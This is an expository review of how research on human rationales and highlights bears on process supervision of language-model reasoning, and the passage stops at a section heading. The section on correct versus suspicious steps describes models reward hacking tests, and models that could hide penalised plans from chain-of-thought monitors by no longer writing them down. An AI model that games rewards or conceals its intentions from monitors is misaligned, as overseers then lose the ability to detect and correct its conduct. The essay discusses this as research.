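# What research on human rationales predicts for supervising the reasoning of AI models

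## Human rationales, process supervision and the comparison between them

Supervised learning trains a model on examples that people have labelled, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", or arithmetic problems with their answers. A human rationale is a person's stated reason for such a label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, collected phrases that justified the labels of film reviews, and a large literature on training with reasons has followed. Process supervision is a later form of the idea, used with large language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It trains them with feedback on the individual steps of that reasoning.

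Process supervision and training on human rationales both aim to teach a model why an answer is right, in the hope that it will learn faster and base its answers on better reasons. Training on rationales is the older practice, and its record is long and mixed. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, call learning from rationales intuitive but "elusive in practice". That record might help predict what happens when developers supervise the reasoning of current models, but only as far as the two practices are alike.

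### One problem, five kinds of supervision

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's attempt at roughly this problem: if a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day, how many masks does he use in two days? A trainer could use the problem in five ways.

| Form of supervision | What the trainer supplies |
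|---|---|
| Label alone | 12 |
| Label with highlights | 12, with "twice every time", "three times a day" and "two days" marked in the question |
| Label with a written explanation | 12, because he needs two masks for each of six outings |
| Worked solution to imitate | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day; 6 × 2 = 12 masks in two days; the answer is 12 |
| Step grades on the model's own solution | First step right, second step wrong |

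The last row depends on what the model wrote. In its first step, the model correctly calculated six masks a day. In its second, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get 12. Uesato and colleagues picked this as a bad case, and it is useful here because the model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

A highlight marks the parts of the input that support the label. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) represents it as a list of scores, one for each word, usually 0 or 1 in practice. A written explanation is free text, so it may contain things that the input does not. For example, the six outings in the table appear nowhere in the question. In another example, from the survey, a model must judge whether "the child has brown hair" fits a description of a blond child. Highlights can mark "blond" and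 "brown", but only a written explanation can state that one rules out the other. Free text also creates a risk of label leakage, in which an explanation gives away the label through its form or wording rather than its reasoning.

Researchers use the term "rationale" loosely. In *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call highlights extractive rationales and written explanations abstractive rationales. They found that some researchers have also used "annotator rationale" for highlights that a model produced. The narrow sense, a reason that comes from a person, is the one that matters for training.

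The explanation and the worked solution in the table differ mainly in whether they come before or after the answer. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes both orders as formulas. When the model answers first, it draws the answer $\hat{y}$ from $p(\hat{y} \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question, and then the explanation $z$ from $p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$. With a chain of thought, it draws the reasoning $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$ and then the answer from $p(\hat{y} \mid x, r)$. The text can affect the answer it accompanies only if the model generates the text first.

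Outcome supervision is training feedback that depends only on the final answer, so the mask solution earns full marks. Process supervision would mark its second step wrong. Uesato and colleagues also count imitation of worked solutions as process-based, since the model learns from every step. They define trace error as the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Emadi (2026) points out in *The Critical Horizon* that the learner sees the whole solution under either kind of supervision. Outcome supervision just doesn't include feedback on each step.

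People cannot grade every solution a model writes in training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to do the grading. An outcome reward model learns only from whether final answers were right, while a process reward model learns to score each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label steps positive, negative or neutral, trained a model to predict those labels, and scored each solution by multiplying the model's probabilities that each step was correct. If such a model gave the two mask steps probabilities of 0.98 and 0.05, the solution would score 0.049, whether or not its final answer was right.

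In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. For a reasoning model, the reward can come from checking the answer or from either kind of reward model. A developer can also leave the reasoning model unchanged and use the reward model only to choose among its solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did.

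### What a reason adds to a label

Zaidan and colleagues reduced each review to the presence or absence of 17,744 words and punctuation marks. From a positive label, the learner could tell only that some combination of these made the review positive. Working out which ones deserve credit is the credit assignment problem, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to Minsky in 1961 and Sutton in 1984. With enough reviews, a learner can solve it by comparison, since "enchanting" appears mostly in positive reviews while "Thursday" appears in positive and negative ones alike. Highlighting "enchanting" makes some of those comparisons unnecessary, so Zaidan and colleagues described rationales as a "shortcut". They wanted to improve sample efficiency, which is how much accuracy a method gets from a given number of training examples.

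Lightman and colleagues make the same argument about reasoning. If a 20-step solution ends in a wrong answer, the first mistake could be in any of the 20 steps. Grading each step shows which one, while labeling only the outcome does not. Outcome labels are even less informative on hard problems, because most solutions contain an error and another "wrong" label adds little. When a solution has no mistakes, both kinds of feedback give the same information.

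The mask solution poses a different problem, because the outcome label rewards a false step along with a true one. How often that happens depends on the task. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) checked 50 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on grade-school maths and found only one with incorrect reasoning. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of guessing a free-form number, and reports that right answers from wrong reasoning were much more common with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Most rationale research has dealt with classification, where a model chooses among a few labels, so in this respect the older field had more to gain from reasons than arithmetic does.

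Theorists disagree about how many examples step grades should save. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that outcome supervision needs more examples than process supervision, by a factor that grows as $n/\ln n$ for a chain of $n$ steps, or about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. Emadi's model predicts a much larger saving. In it, each step weakens the signal from earlier steps by a factor $\eta$ below 1, so the signal about step $t$ in the outcome of an $H$-step chain shrinks as $\eta^{H-t}$. With $\eta = 0.85$ and 50 steps, about 0.03% of the signal from the start remains at the end. The number of examples a learner needs to recover the signal grows exponentially with the number of steps between step $t$ and the outcome.

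Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a milder conclusion. Their method fits a reward to every step so that the step rewards add up to the observed total, and then trains on the fitted rewards. With $n$ solutions, the error in valuing a new policy (a new version of the model that writes the solutions) grows at most in proportion to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

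where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. $C$ measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some situation and how often the training data contain it. For a fixed error and a fixed $C$, the bound on $n$ grows with the cube of the chain's length, which is expensive but a long way from exponential.

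So the main question is whether $C$ stays modest. Emadi argues that it also grows exponentially in long chains, in which case the milder theorem would not cover them. Emadi also assumes that, for tasks of this kind, an answer is right only if every step is right, and the mask solution violates that assumption. Neither theorem settles the practical question, but together they show that "a reason narrows the search" can be true whether the benefit is a small constant or the difference between possible and impossible.

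Researchers also hope that human rationales and process supervision will improve what a model learns. Hartmann and Sonntag list better performance on new kinds of data and less reliance on misleading patterns among the aims of rationale training. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the benefit of process supervision as a chain of thought "endorsed by humans", and adds that nobody yet knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

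### Looking right and being the real reason

People may endorse a reason that played no part in the model's decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which researchers often measure by how closely it matches a human one. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the answer. A text generator trained on human explanations and attached to a classifier will tend to produce plausible explanations, but nothing in the training makes them faithful.

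If "there are 2 days in a day" in the mask solution were replaced with "he does this for two days", the text would be entirely plausible, but reading it would not show whether the model multiplied by two for that reason. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning need not match what goes on inside the network, where most of the computation happens. Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the highlighted words or altering a step of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Sun treats the validity of these tests as an open problem, since nobody can observe a model's true reasoning for comparison.

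The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters for research on both human rationales and process supervision. Training on human highlights, explanations or step grades directly targets plausibility, so any gain in faithfulness has to be a side effect.

### Where the comparison strains

Highlights mark text that exists before training begins, and the trainer uses them to change which words a model relies on when it reads. With step grades, the model writes the text being graded, so the text changes as the model learns. Lightman and colleagues collected step grades in ten rounds, each time showing labellers wrong solutions that the latest reward model had rated highly. A model can also evade supervision more easily when it writes than when it reads, because it can change its wording without changing how it reaches answers.

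The training pressure also differs. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) sorts earlier methods by whether they use an explanation as a target to reproduce, an extra input, or a prior (a constraint on which models the training favours). When a model is trained to imitate a human explanation, matching the explanation earns the best possible score. Reinforcement learning against a grader rewards anything the grader scores highly, including work it overrates by mistake. Researchers call the exploitation of such mistakes reward hacking. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) gives it as a reason some groups avoid a learned step grader and instead estimate a step's worth by sampling many continuations from it. Choosing the best of many finished solutions also favours those the grader overrates, but less strongly, because the model that writes them does not change. Results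 from imitation are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning, and are probably too optimistic.

The models also differed in prior knowledge. Zaidan and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which does little more than add up a weight for each word, on at most 1,800 reviews. It started with no knowledge of English, so almost any hint gave it new information. Lightman and colleagues started from GPT-4. Hase and Bansal suggest that for some tasks, human explanations may add nothing to what a pretrained model has already learned or could infer. If they are right, the data savings seen in the early experiments should shrink as models improve, at least on tasks where the model did poorly because it had not learned what the task required.

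Rationales came from people, but step labels can come from people, automatic methods or a mixture of the two, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a grader without step labels. The grader writes out its reasoning, then a verdict on each step, then a verdict on the final answer, and is rewarded only for the last verdict. A 4-billion-parameter grader trained on 3,200 solutions scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in worked solutions, ahead of every other trained process reward model in the comparison. Jia and colleagues would expect a result like this. Because people no longer supply all the step labels, findings about careless or inconsistent annotators apply to only part of current practice.

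The difference that most favours process supervision is that a chain of thought can carry out part of the computation behind an answer, while a highlight on a film review cannot. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that a 137-billion-parameter model called LaMDA solved 6.5% of grade-school maths problems when it answered directly, 14.3% when it reasoned first, and 6.1% when it gave the same sort of reasoning after the answer. On a task of joining the last letters of words, it scored 5.8% when answering directly, 77.5% when reasoning first and zero when reasoning afterwards. The benefit depended on model size, and a 420-million-parameter version of LaMDA did worse on the maths problems with a chain of thought than without one.

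*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why it matters so much whether reasoning is written before or after the answer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers. To carry out a long enough series of dependent steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text serves as working memory. On hard problems, the model must therefore be using some of its written reasoning, which we can't assume of an explanation written after a label.

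*Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) falls between research on human rationales and process supervision. It provided about 100,000 algebra problems with written rationales, and trained a model to write the rationale first and then derive the answer from it. Learning failed without the rationales because "the search space is too unconstrained". This is the most favourable case for the credit assignment argument, since the rationale both narrows the search and contains the steps that compute the answer.

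### Correct steps and suspicious ones

Process supervision can reward things other than correctness. Korbak and colleagues mention training a chain of thought to be shorter, to keep to a style or to leave out offensive content. A developer can also have an automated monitor read the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, for example by cheating on a test. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a model's conduct from its chain of thought. Monitoring becomes training when the developer penalises the model for what the monitor finds.

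Grading reasoning for correctness and grading it for intent need separate evidence. When the grade is for correctness, the straightforward way for a model to improve it is to write a better step, and the final answer can be used to partly check the grader. When the grade is for intent, a model can improve it either by giving up a penalized plan or by no longer mentioning it. Reinforcement learning on outcomes alone puts no direct pressure on the reasoning text. According to Korbak and colleagues, this is why models that exploit a flaw in a test have often written "Let's hack" or something equally plain. They warn that training directly on the text could make it a less faithful record, but allow that some forms of process supervision might improve a model's conduct enough to justify a small loss of monitorability.

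## Highlighted evidence as a training signal

A standard classifier learns from texts and their labels, so a researcher who has collected highlights must first find somewhere to put them. Most put them in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Hartmann and Sonntag write the usual form as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLS}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{EXP}}$$

where the first term measures errors in the labels and the second measures the distance between the words a person marked and the words the model relied on. The main methods differ in how they measure reliance, and in what they assume about words that nobody marked.

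### Deleting the evidence

Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to mark the words and phrases in film reviews that would best persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. For each marked phrase, they made a contrast example, a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. The copy lacks some of the evidence, so a good classifier should be less confident about it than about the original.

They built this idea into their linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), in which a positive total of word weights means a positive review. Let $x_i$ list the words in review $i$, let $y_i$ be its label (+1 or −1) and let $w$ be the weights. An ordinary SVM looks for the smallest weights for which $y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \geq 1$. If $v_{ij}$ is the same review without its $j$th highlight, the contrast constraint is

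$$y_i\, w \cdot (x_i - v_{ij}) \geq \mu$$

where $\mu$ sets how far the score must fall when the phrase goes.

Take the three-word review "Enchanting Thursday matinee", labelled positive, with "enchanting" highlighted. From the label alone, the learner needs three weights that add up to at least 1. The smallest such weights, measured by the sum of their squares, are a third each, so "Thursday" gets as much credit as "enchanting". Deleting the highlight leaves "Thursday matinee", and the contrast constraint becomes

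$$(w_{\text{enchanting}} + w_{\text{Thursday}} + w_{\text{matinee}}) - (w_{\text{Thursday}} + w_{\text{matinee}}) = w_{\text{enchanting}} \geq \mu$$

Now suppose the next review is "Dull Thursday matinee", and the learner has never seen the word "dull".

| Training | enchanting | Thursday | matinee | Score for "Dull Thursday matinee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
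| Label and highlight, $\mu = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Label and highlight, $\mu = 1$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label-only classifier assigns a fairly high probability to the second review being positive. With the larger margin, the classifier assigns equal probability to positive and negative, which is reasonable given two uninformative words and one unknown word.

The real method treats highlights as hints and allows exceptions at a price. Each constraint gets a slack variable $\xi$, which measures how badly the classifier violates it, and training minimises

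$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i + C_{\text{contrast}}\sum_{i,j}\xi_{ij}$$

The two constants set the penalties for getting a label wrong and for disregarding a highlight. The contrast constraint does not directly limit unmarked words, so the classifier can still learn from evidence the annotator did not highlight. This matters because the guidelines instructed annotators not to look for every reason and allowed them to skim plot summaries.

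### What the highlights were worth

In a study by Zaidan and colleagues, one of the researchers highlighted phrases in 1,800 film reviews, typically eight or nine per review. The team trained models on up to 1,600 of these reviews and tested them on 200 others. With all 1,600, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. The team then repeated the training with highlights on only half of the reviews.

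| Training reviews | No highlights | Highlights on half | Highlights on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

Half the highlights gave nearly all of the gain. The classifier trained on 800 reviews, 400 of them highlighted, also beat the one trained on 1,600 labels alone. The 400 sets of highlights therefore helped more than 800 extra labels, which made highlighting worthwhile even though it roughly doubled the time most annotators spent on a review. Once 800 reviews had highlights, adding more made no statistically detectable difference. Thoroughness within a review also mattered little, since randomly discarding some highlights from every review gave about the same results as discarding all of them from some reviews.

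But when Zaidan and colleagues trained an ordinary SVM on the highlighted phrases alone, it did much worse than one trained on whole reviews, and even worse than one trained on reviews with the highlights removed. Removing the highlights also hurt performance badly, so the annotator had clearly marked important evidence. The rest of the text also contained many weaker clues, though, and a classifier that never saw them had learned little that it could use to classify a new, unmarked review.

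### Modelling the annotator

Deleting a phrase works for film reviews because most words are missing from most reviews anyway. It works less well for images, since no pixel value means "nothing here". Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, avoided deletion by modelling how a person decides what to mark. They chose the classifier's weights $\theta$ together with a description $\phi$ of the annotator's habits, so as to maximise

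$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\; p_\phi(r_i \mid x_i, y_i, \theta)\; \cdot\; p_{\text{prior}}(\theta, \phi)$$

Here $r_i$ is the set of highlights in review $i$. The first factor is high when the classifier predicts the labels well. The second is high when the classifier's weights make the annotator's highlights likely. The prior discourages extreme values. If an annotator keeps highlighting "enchanting" while the classifier gives it no weight, the second factor is low, and training can raise it by giving the word more weight.

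The annotator model tags each word as inside or outside a highlight. Two of its features measure how strongly the annotator tends to include words that support the label and leave out words that count against it. Others describe habits, such as how long the highlights run and whether they stop at punctuation. With these features, the model can account for a word like "the" in the middle of a highlight without treating it as evidence. In one fitted example, "succeeds" had a classifier weight of 0.13, which made its odds of being highlighted in a positive review seven times those of a word with no weight.

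Zaidan and Eisner deliberately left features for particular words out of the annotator model. A feature recording that a person often marks "great" would have predicted the highlights better, but the annotator model could then have accounted for them without any change to the classifier. Because all such information had to go through $\theta$, the model could account for a person's reasons only by changing how it reached its answers. They found that six of their 115 features gave almost all of the gain in classification, while the rest mainly helped to predict where the highlights would fall. Even in this small system, getting better at reproducing human reasons did not necessarily mean getting better at the task.

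Another problem was that there was far more highlight data than label data. A set of 100 reviews has 100 labels but about 74,000 words, each either marked or unmarked. At first, training improved the fit to the highlights but worsened the fit to the labels, and accuracy dropped noticeably. Multiplying the highlight term in the log of the objective by a constant, typically between 1/300 and 1/50, fixed this.

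With 100 training reviews, the method worked for all four annotators whose highlights they tested, and it beat the contrast constraint each time.

| Annotator | SVM, labels only | SVM with contrast examples | Log-linear model, labels only | Log-linear model with annotator model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 72% | 75% | 71% | 76% |
| A3 | 72% | 73% | 73% | 76% |
| A4 | 72% | 74% | 71% | 77% |
| A5 | 70% | 72% | 70% | 74% |

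Zaidan and Eisner modeled how each annotator chose what to highlight. When they paired one annotator's highlights with the model of another's habits, accuracy usually fell, though it mostly stayed above that of a classifier trained only on labels.

For annotator A0, the gain from contrast examples did not shrink overall as labels accumulated. It was 2.0 points with 20 reviews, 3.0 with 100, 2.4 with 800 and 3.7 with 1,600. This complicates the idea that reasons matter most when labels are scarce. One likely explanation is that labels were still scarce at 1,600 reviews, because the classifier had 17,744 weights to set, or about eleven for every label.

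### Penalising reliance on the wrong inputs

A neural network has no single weight for each word, so researchers need another measure of what it relies on. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient, which is how quickly the output changes when an input changes slightly. They had annotators mark the inputs that should *not* matter, setting $A_{nd} = 1$ if input $d$ is irrelevant to example $n$, and minimised

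$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

where $k$ runs over the possible labels and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to label $k$. The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises sensitivity to inputs marked irrelevant, and the third keeps the network's parameters small. They recommend setting $\lambda_1$ so that the first two terms have roughly equal size. If it is far too large, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

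Rewarding large gradients on the relevant inputs is a problem, though it may seem more natural. A network can assign an answer such high probability that a slight change to even a decisive input barely alters the output. The right gradient is then small, and nobody knows in advance how small.

In the toy review, this penalty would lower the weights of "Thursday" and "matinee", whereas the contrast constraint raises the weight of "enchanting". The results are similar in this example, but the assumptions differ. Turning highlights into a gradient penalty treats every unmarked word as irrelevant, which is wrong whenever the annotator has missed a relevant one. Ross and colleagues made the penalty soft partly because human annotations can be imprecise.

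"Right for the Right Reasons" is mainly about robustness, and its penalty for relying on irrelevant inputs restored accuracy on test data from which a misleading cue had been removed. The paper also reports how much data the penalty saved, using images of 25 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners always matched and the three pixels at the top middle all differed. In the other class, neither was true, so a network could sort the images by either rule. The network needed almost 10,000 images to reach 95% accuracy when trained on labels alone, but fewer than 100 with a penalty on every pixel except the corners.

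A penalty on the corners had the opposite effect. It pushed the network towards the top-middle rule, and accuracy was worse than with labels alone until the training set was fairly large. Ross and colleagues suggest that this rule is harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four. Each annotation pointed to a rule that separated the classes, so a valid reason can slow learning if it steers a model towards a harder pattern.

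In transformers, researchers often apply the same idea to attention, the weights a network uses to combine information from different words. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, added a term to the classification loss that measures how far the attention on each word is from the person's highlighting, coded as 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses a similar loss based on squared differences, but applies it only to posts that annotators labelled hateful or offensive and highlighted.

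A more flexible version appears in *Less Is Moral* (2026), which concerns detecting moral values in text. A separate component learns to predict human highlights, and the classifier blends those predictions with its ordinary attention:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{base}} + \alpha\, a^{\text{rat}}$$

Training sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so the classifier can give the highlights less influence if they do not help.

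Multi-task learning is a looser alternative that trains one network to predict both the labels and the highlights, with most of its parameters shared. The label doesn't have to depend on the highlighted words. Zaidan and Eisner had avoided this problem by making both predictions depend on the classifier's weights. Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no direct comparisons between methods. In the one they cite for highlights, multi-task learning needed more examples than a penalty on feature importance and performed slightly worse.

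### Hiding everything except the evidence

The strictest design makes the answer depend on the selected words by hiding all the others. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained an extractor to choose words and a predictor to answer from those words alone. They used no human highlights. Instead, they added a penalty to the prediction error:

$$\lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t \lvert z_t - z_{t-1} \rvert$$

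where $z_t$ is 1 if the extractor selects word $t$ and 0 otherwise. The first term keeps the selection short, and the second favours whole phrases over scattered words.

They tested it on beer reviews from a collection of about 1.5 million, in which people had written about a beer's appearance, smell and taste and rated each separately. When the system predicted the appearance rating, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 81% for an attention-based model and 38% for an SVM. So with enough ratings, a network could learn where the evidence was without anyone pointing to it, which leaves human highlights with much less to add.

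Human highlights can take the place of the length penalty. *ERASER* (2019) made this easier to study by putting seven datasets with human highlights into a common format. Carton and colleagues describe the supervised version in two steps. An extractor $g$ reads the text $x$ and outputs a mask $\hat{\alpha}$, and a predictor $f$ answers from the masked text $m(x, \hat{\alpha})$:

$$g(x) \rightarrow \hat{\alpha}, \qquad f(m(x, \hat{\alpha})) \rightarrow \hat{y}$$

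Training then minimises

$$\ell(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ell(\alpha_i, \hat{\alpha}_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $T$ is the number of words and $\alpha_i$ is 1 if a person highlighted word $i$. The second part is the rationale loss. The price of this design is that when the extractor misses something, the predictor never sees it.

### Why the later gains were small

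Carton and colleagues wrote that, by 2021, methods of this kind had generally failed to improve accuracy significantly. To find out why, they first checked how much accuracy there was to gain. They trained BERT, a pretrained transformer, on three tasks. In MultiRC, the model reads a passage and judges whether a proposed answer to a question is right. In FEVER, it checks a claim against Wikipedia text. In E-SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

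Carton and colleagues then removed everything from the test passages except the human highlights. On MultiRC, accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. One passage described a birthday party, and the question asked how many people Susan had called. An extractor trained without human highlights missed the sentence saying that she had five friends, and the system answered incorrectly. The same system answered correctly when given the human highlights. On FEVER, the highlights made no difference, and on E-SNLI they lowered accuracy. Further training on highlighted text brought E-SNLI accuracy close to 100%, but the researchers attributed this mostly to label leakage.

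On MultiRC, BERT answered 26% of the examples wrongly when it saw only the highlights, but it would have answered 27% of those correctly from the whole passage. The highlights therefore spoiled about 7 answers in every 100, and the six-point net gain implies that they corrected about 13. Highlights can mislead by omitting key evidence, as in a FEVER example where the claim was that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. and the annotator's highlight left out the statement that the company belongs to the Wanda Group.

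The benefit of highlights depends heavily on how complete they are. Carton and colleagues removed words from the highlights at random and found that the benefit on MultiRC vanished once about 40% were missing. Adding an equal number of irrelevant words did far less damage. On FEVER and E-SNLI, the highlights had to be more than 90% complete to help at all.

This explains much of the disappointing performance, because nobody supplies highlights for new text and the extractor has to find the evidence itself. On MultiRC, the standard extractor found only 53% of the highlighted words, short of the roughly 60% needed to improve on ordinary BERT. The whole system scored 67.0%, slightly below BERT. The human highlights contained useful information, but the extractor missed too much of it for the system to benefit. A process reward model is in a similar position, since it imitates human grades on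 solutions that no person has checked.

Carton and colleagues made three changes to reduce the damage from missed words. They penalised the extractor more for missing a highlighted word than for adding an extra one, had it select whole sentences, and tagged words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones. On MultiRC, combining all three worked best, and the extractor found 78% of the highlighted words.

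| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Standard extractor and predictor, trained on highlights | Best modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The final gains therefore range from 0.4 to 3 points, and the smallest is not statistically significant. They are probably slightly overstated, since each is the best result from 72 variants on MultiRC and FEVER, and from 36 on E-SNLI. Every winning version tagged the evidence instead of hiding the other words, so the predictor could again read the whole text and its answer was no longer tied to the evidence.

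A fourth change was to skip the rationale loss for the quarter of highlights from which BERT could not get the right answer. This had no effect on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, perhaps because the extractor had fewer examples to learn from. If bad highlights were the main problem, skipping them should have helped.

Nor is it easy to tell in advance which datasets will benefit. The three above suggest a simple rule, because the one where highlights helped most as input also gained most from training. Kamp and colleagues looked for a similar rule across six datasets and four small transformers. They used sufficiency, which compares the model's confidence in a label when it sees the full text with its confidence when it sees only the highlights:

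$$\text{suff}(x) = \mathcal{M}(x)_j - \mathcal{M}(r)_j$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(\cdot)_j$ is the probability the model gives to label $j$, and $r$ is the highlighted text. A value near zero means the highlights are about as informative as the whole text. Training on highlights did not reliably help more on datasets whose highlights were more informative by this measure. The gains varied with the task and the model, and the clearest was for BERT on topics it had not seen in training. Kamp and colleagues trained attention instead of an extractor, and measured confidence instead of accuracy, so their finding doesn't refute the simpler rule, but it is a good reason not to rely on that rule.

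### When a reason tells the model something new

Hase and Bansal invented a task in which they controlled exactly what an explanation added. They supplied these artificial explanations as extra text for the model to read. The explanations serve a similar purpose to highlights because they identify which parts of the input matter, though they aren't highlights in the strict sense.

Each example is a sequence of 20 numbers. One begins 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40 and later contains two 27s and seven 17s. Its explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The first number, 962, is an index that goes with two pairs, (80, 40) and (17, 27). The second number, 1, means that the label depends on the first pair. The label is 1 because the sequence contains more 80s than 40s, and the 17s and 27s are a distraction.

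A model could in principle work out the pairs for each index from labels alone, but this is hard with the standard training set, which has 5,000 sequences spread over 500 indexes, or ten for each. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached only 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When Hase and Bansal added a second network that retrieved explanations from the training set, accuracy rose above 98%, even though those explanations were all written for sequences other than the one being classified. Without explanations, accuracy reached only 87% even with 50,000 labeled sequences.

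The advantage of explanations depended on how much the model had to learn. When the 5,000 sequences covered only two indexes, RoBERTa had 2,500 examples of each and did as well without explanations as with them. This also makes sense of the film reviews, because the number of labels a model needs depends on how much it has to learn from them, and 1,600 can be too few for one problem even if 5,000 is plenty for another.

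Hase and Bansal also tested how changing the explanations affected accuracy. Shifting the numbers at random by up to two lowered accuracy to about 92%, even when the system always retrieved explanations for the right index. Splitting each explanation into two halves did not reduce accuracy if retrieval was perfect, but reduced it by 6 to 8 points when the system had to learn what to retrieve. Removing the index from the sequences left the system with no easy way to find the right explanation, and accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.

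The most surprising failure came from simplifying the explanations to only the two numbers the model had to count, leaving out the index and the distracting pair. Accuracy was only about 75%, although a person would find this hint clearer. Hase and Bansal think that the bare pair looked like two more numbers on the end of the sequence, with nothing to mark it as an instruction. The full explanations failed in the same way when the distracting pair gave the same answer as the correct one throughout training, because the model then had no examples from which to learn what the explanations meant.

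From these experiments they drew six conditions for learning from explanations:

1. The explanation helps the model infer something relevant that it could not infer as well from the input alone.
2. Some easily computed feature, like the index, links a new example to the right explanations.
3. Explanations written for some examples are useful for others.
4. The model already knows how to interpret the explanations, or can learn to.
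5. The classifier is reasonably good before the retrieval network starts training.
6. The retrieval network is reasonably good before the classifier starts training.

The last two apply only to systems that retrieve explanations. The others apply more widely, and a true reason can still fail any of them.

Hase and Bansal then tried the method on e-SNLI, SemEval and TACRED, three real datasets with written explanations. In the last two, the model identifies how two things in a sentence are related. Across nine combinations of dataset and training size, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. By comparison, doubling the number of TACRED labels from 5,000 to 10,000 added 1.28 points.

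Hase and Bansal could not say which condition had failed. Having too few explanations may be part of the reason for TACRED, which had 169 for 68,124 training examples, but e-SNLI had one for each of its 549,367. In the shorter version of the paper published in 2022, they suggest that researchers have not yet found the right method, that pretrained models already have the knowledge the explanations contain, or that the labels are enough to teach it. The second seems likely, because the explanations include things that a model pretrained on large amounts of text hardly needs to be told. One from e-SNLI reads "Not all babies are blonde", and one for TACRED points out that the phrase "s husband" appears between two people's names.

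Explanations might be either less or more useful to better models. Hase and Bansal expected these models to need fewer explanations because they store more knowledge, but also to interpret explanations better. By 2022 there was some evidence of the second effect. Hase and Bansal cite early work in which a model with 280 billion parameters learned from explanations in its prompt. Which effect is larger should depend on whether the model lacks knowledge or guidance about how to use it.

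Research on highlights predicts that process supervision, which gives feedback on reasoning steps, will help most when there are few labels relative to how much the model must learn and the model cannot find the relevant evidence, such as the step that went wrong, on its own. The feedback must also cover what matters and be in a form the model can use.

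## Written explanations as training targets

Hase and Bansal gave their model explanations to read and found no reliable gain on real datasets. A more common approach is to train the model to write the explanations. This needs no special training method, because a language model already learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The trainer has to decide where to put the explanation and how much weight to give it, and either choice can make the explanation hurt performance instead of improving it.

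### Before the label, after it, or apart from it

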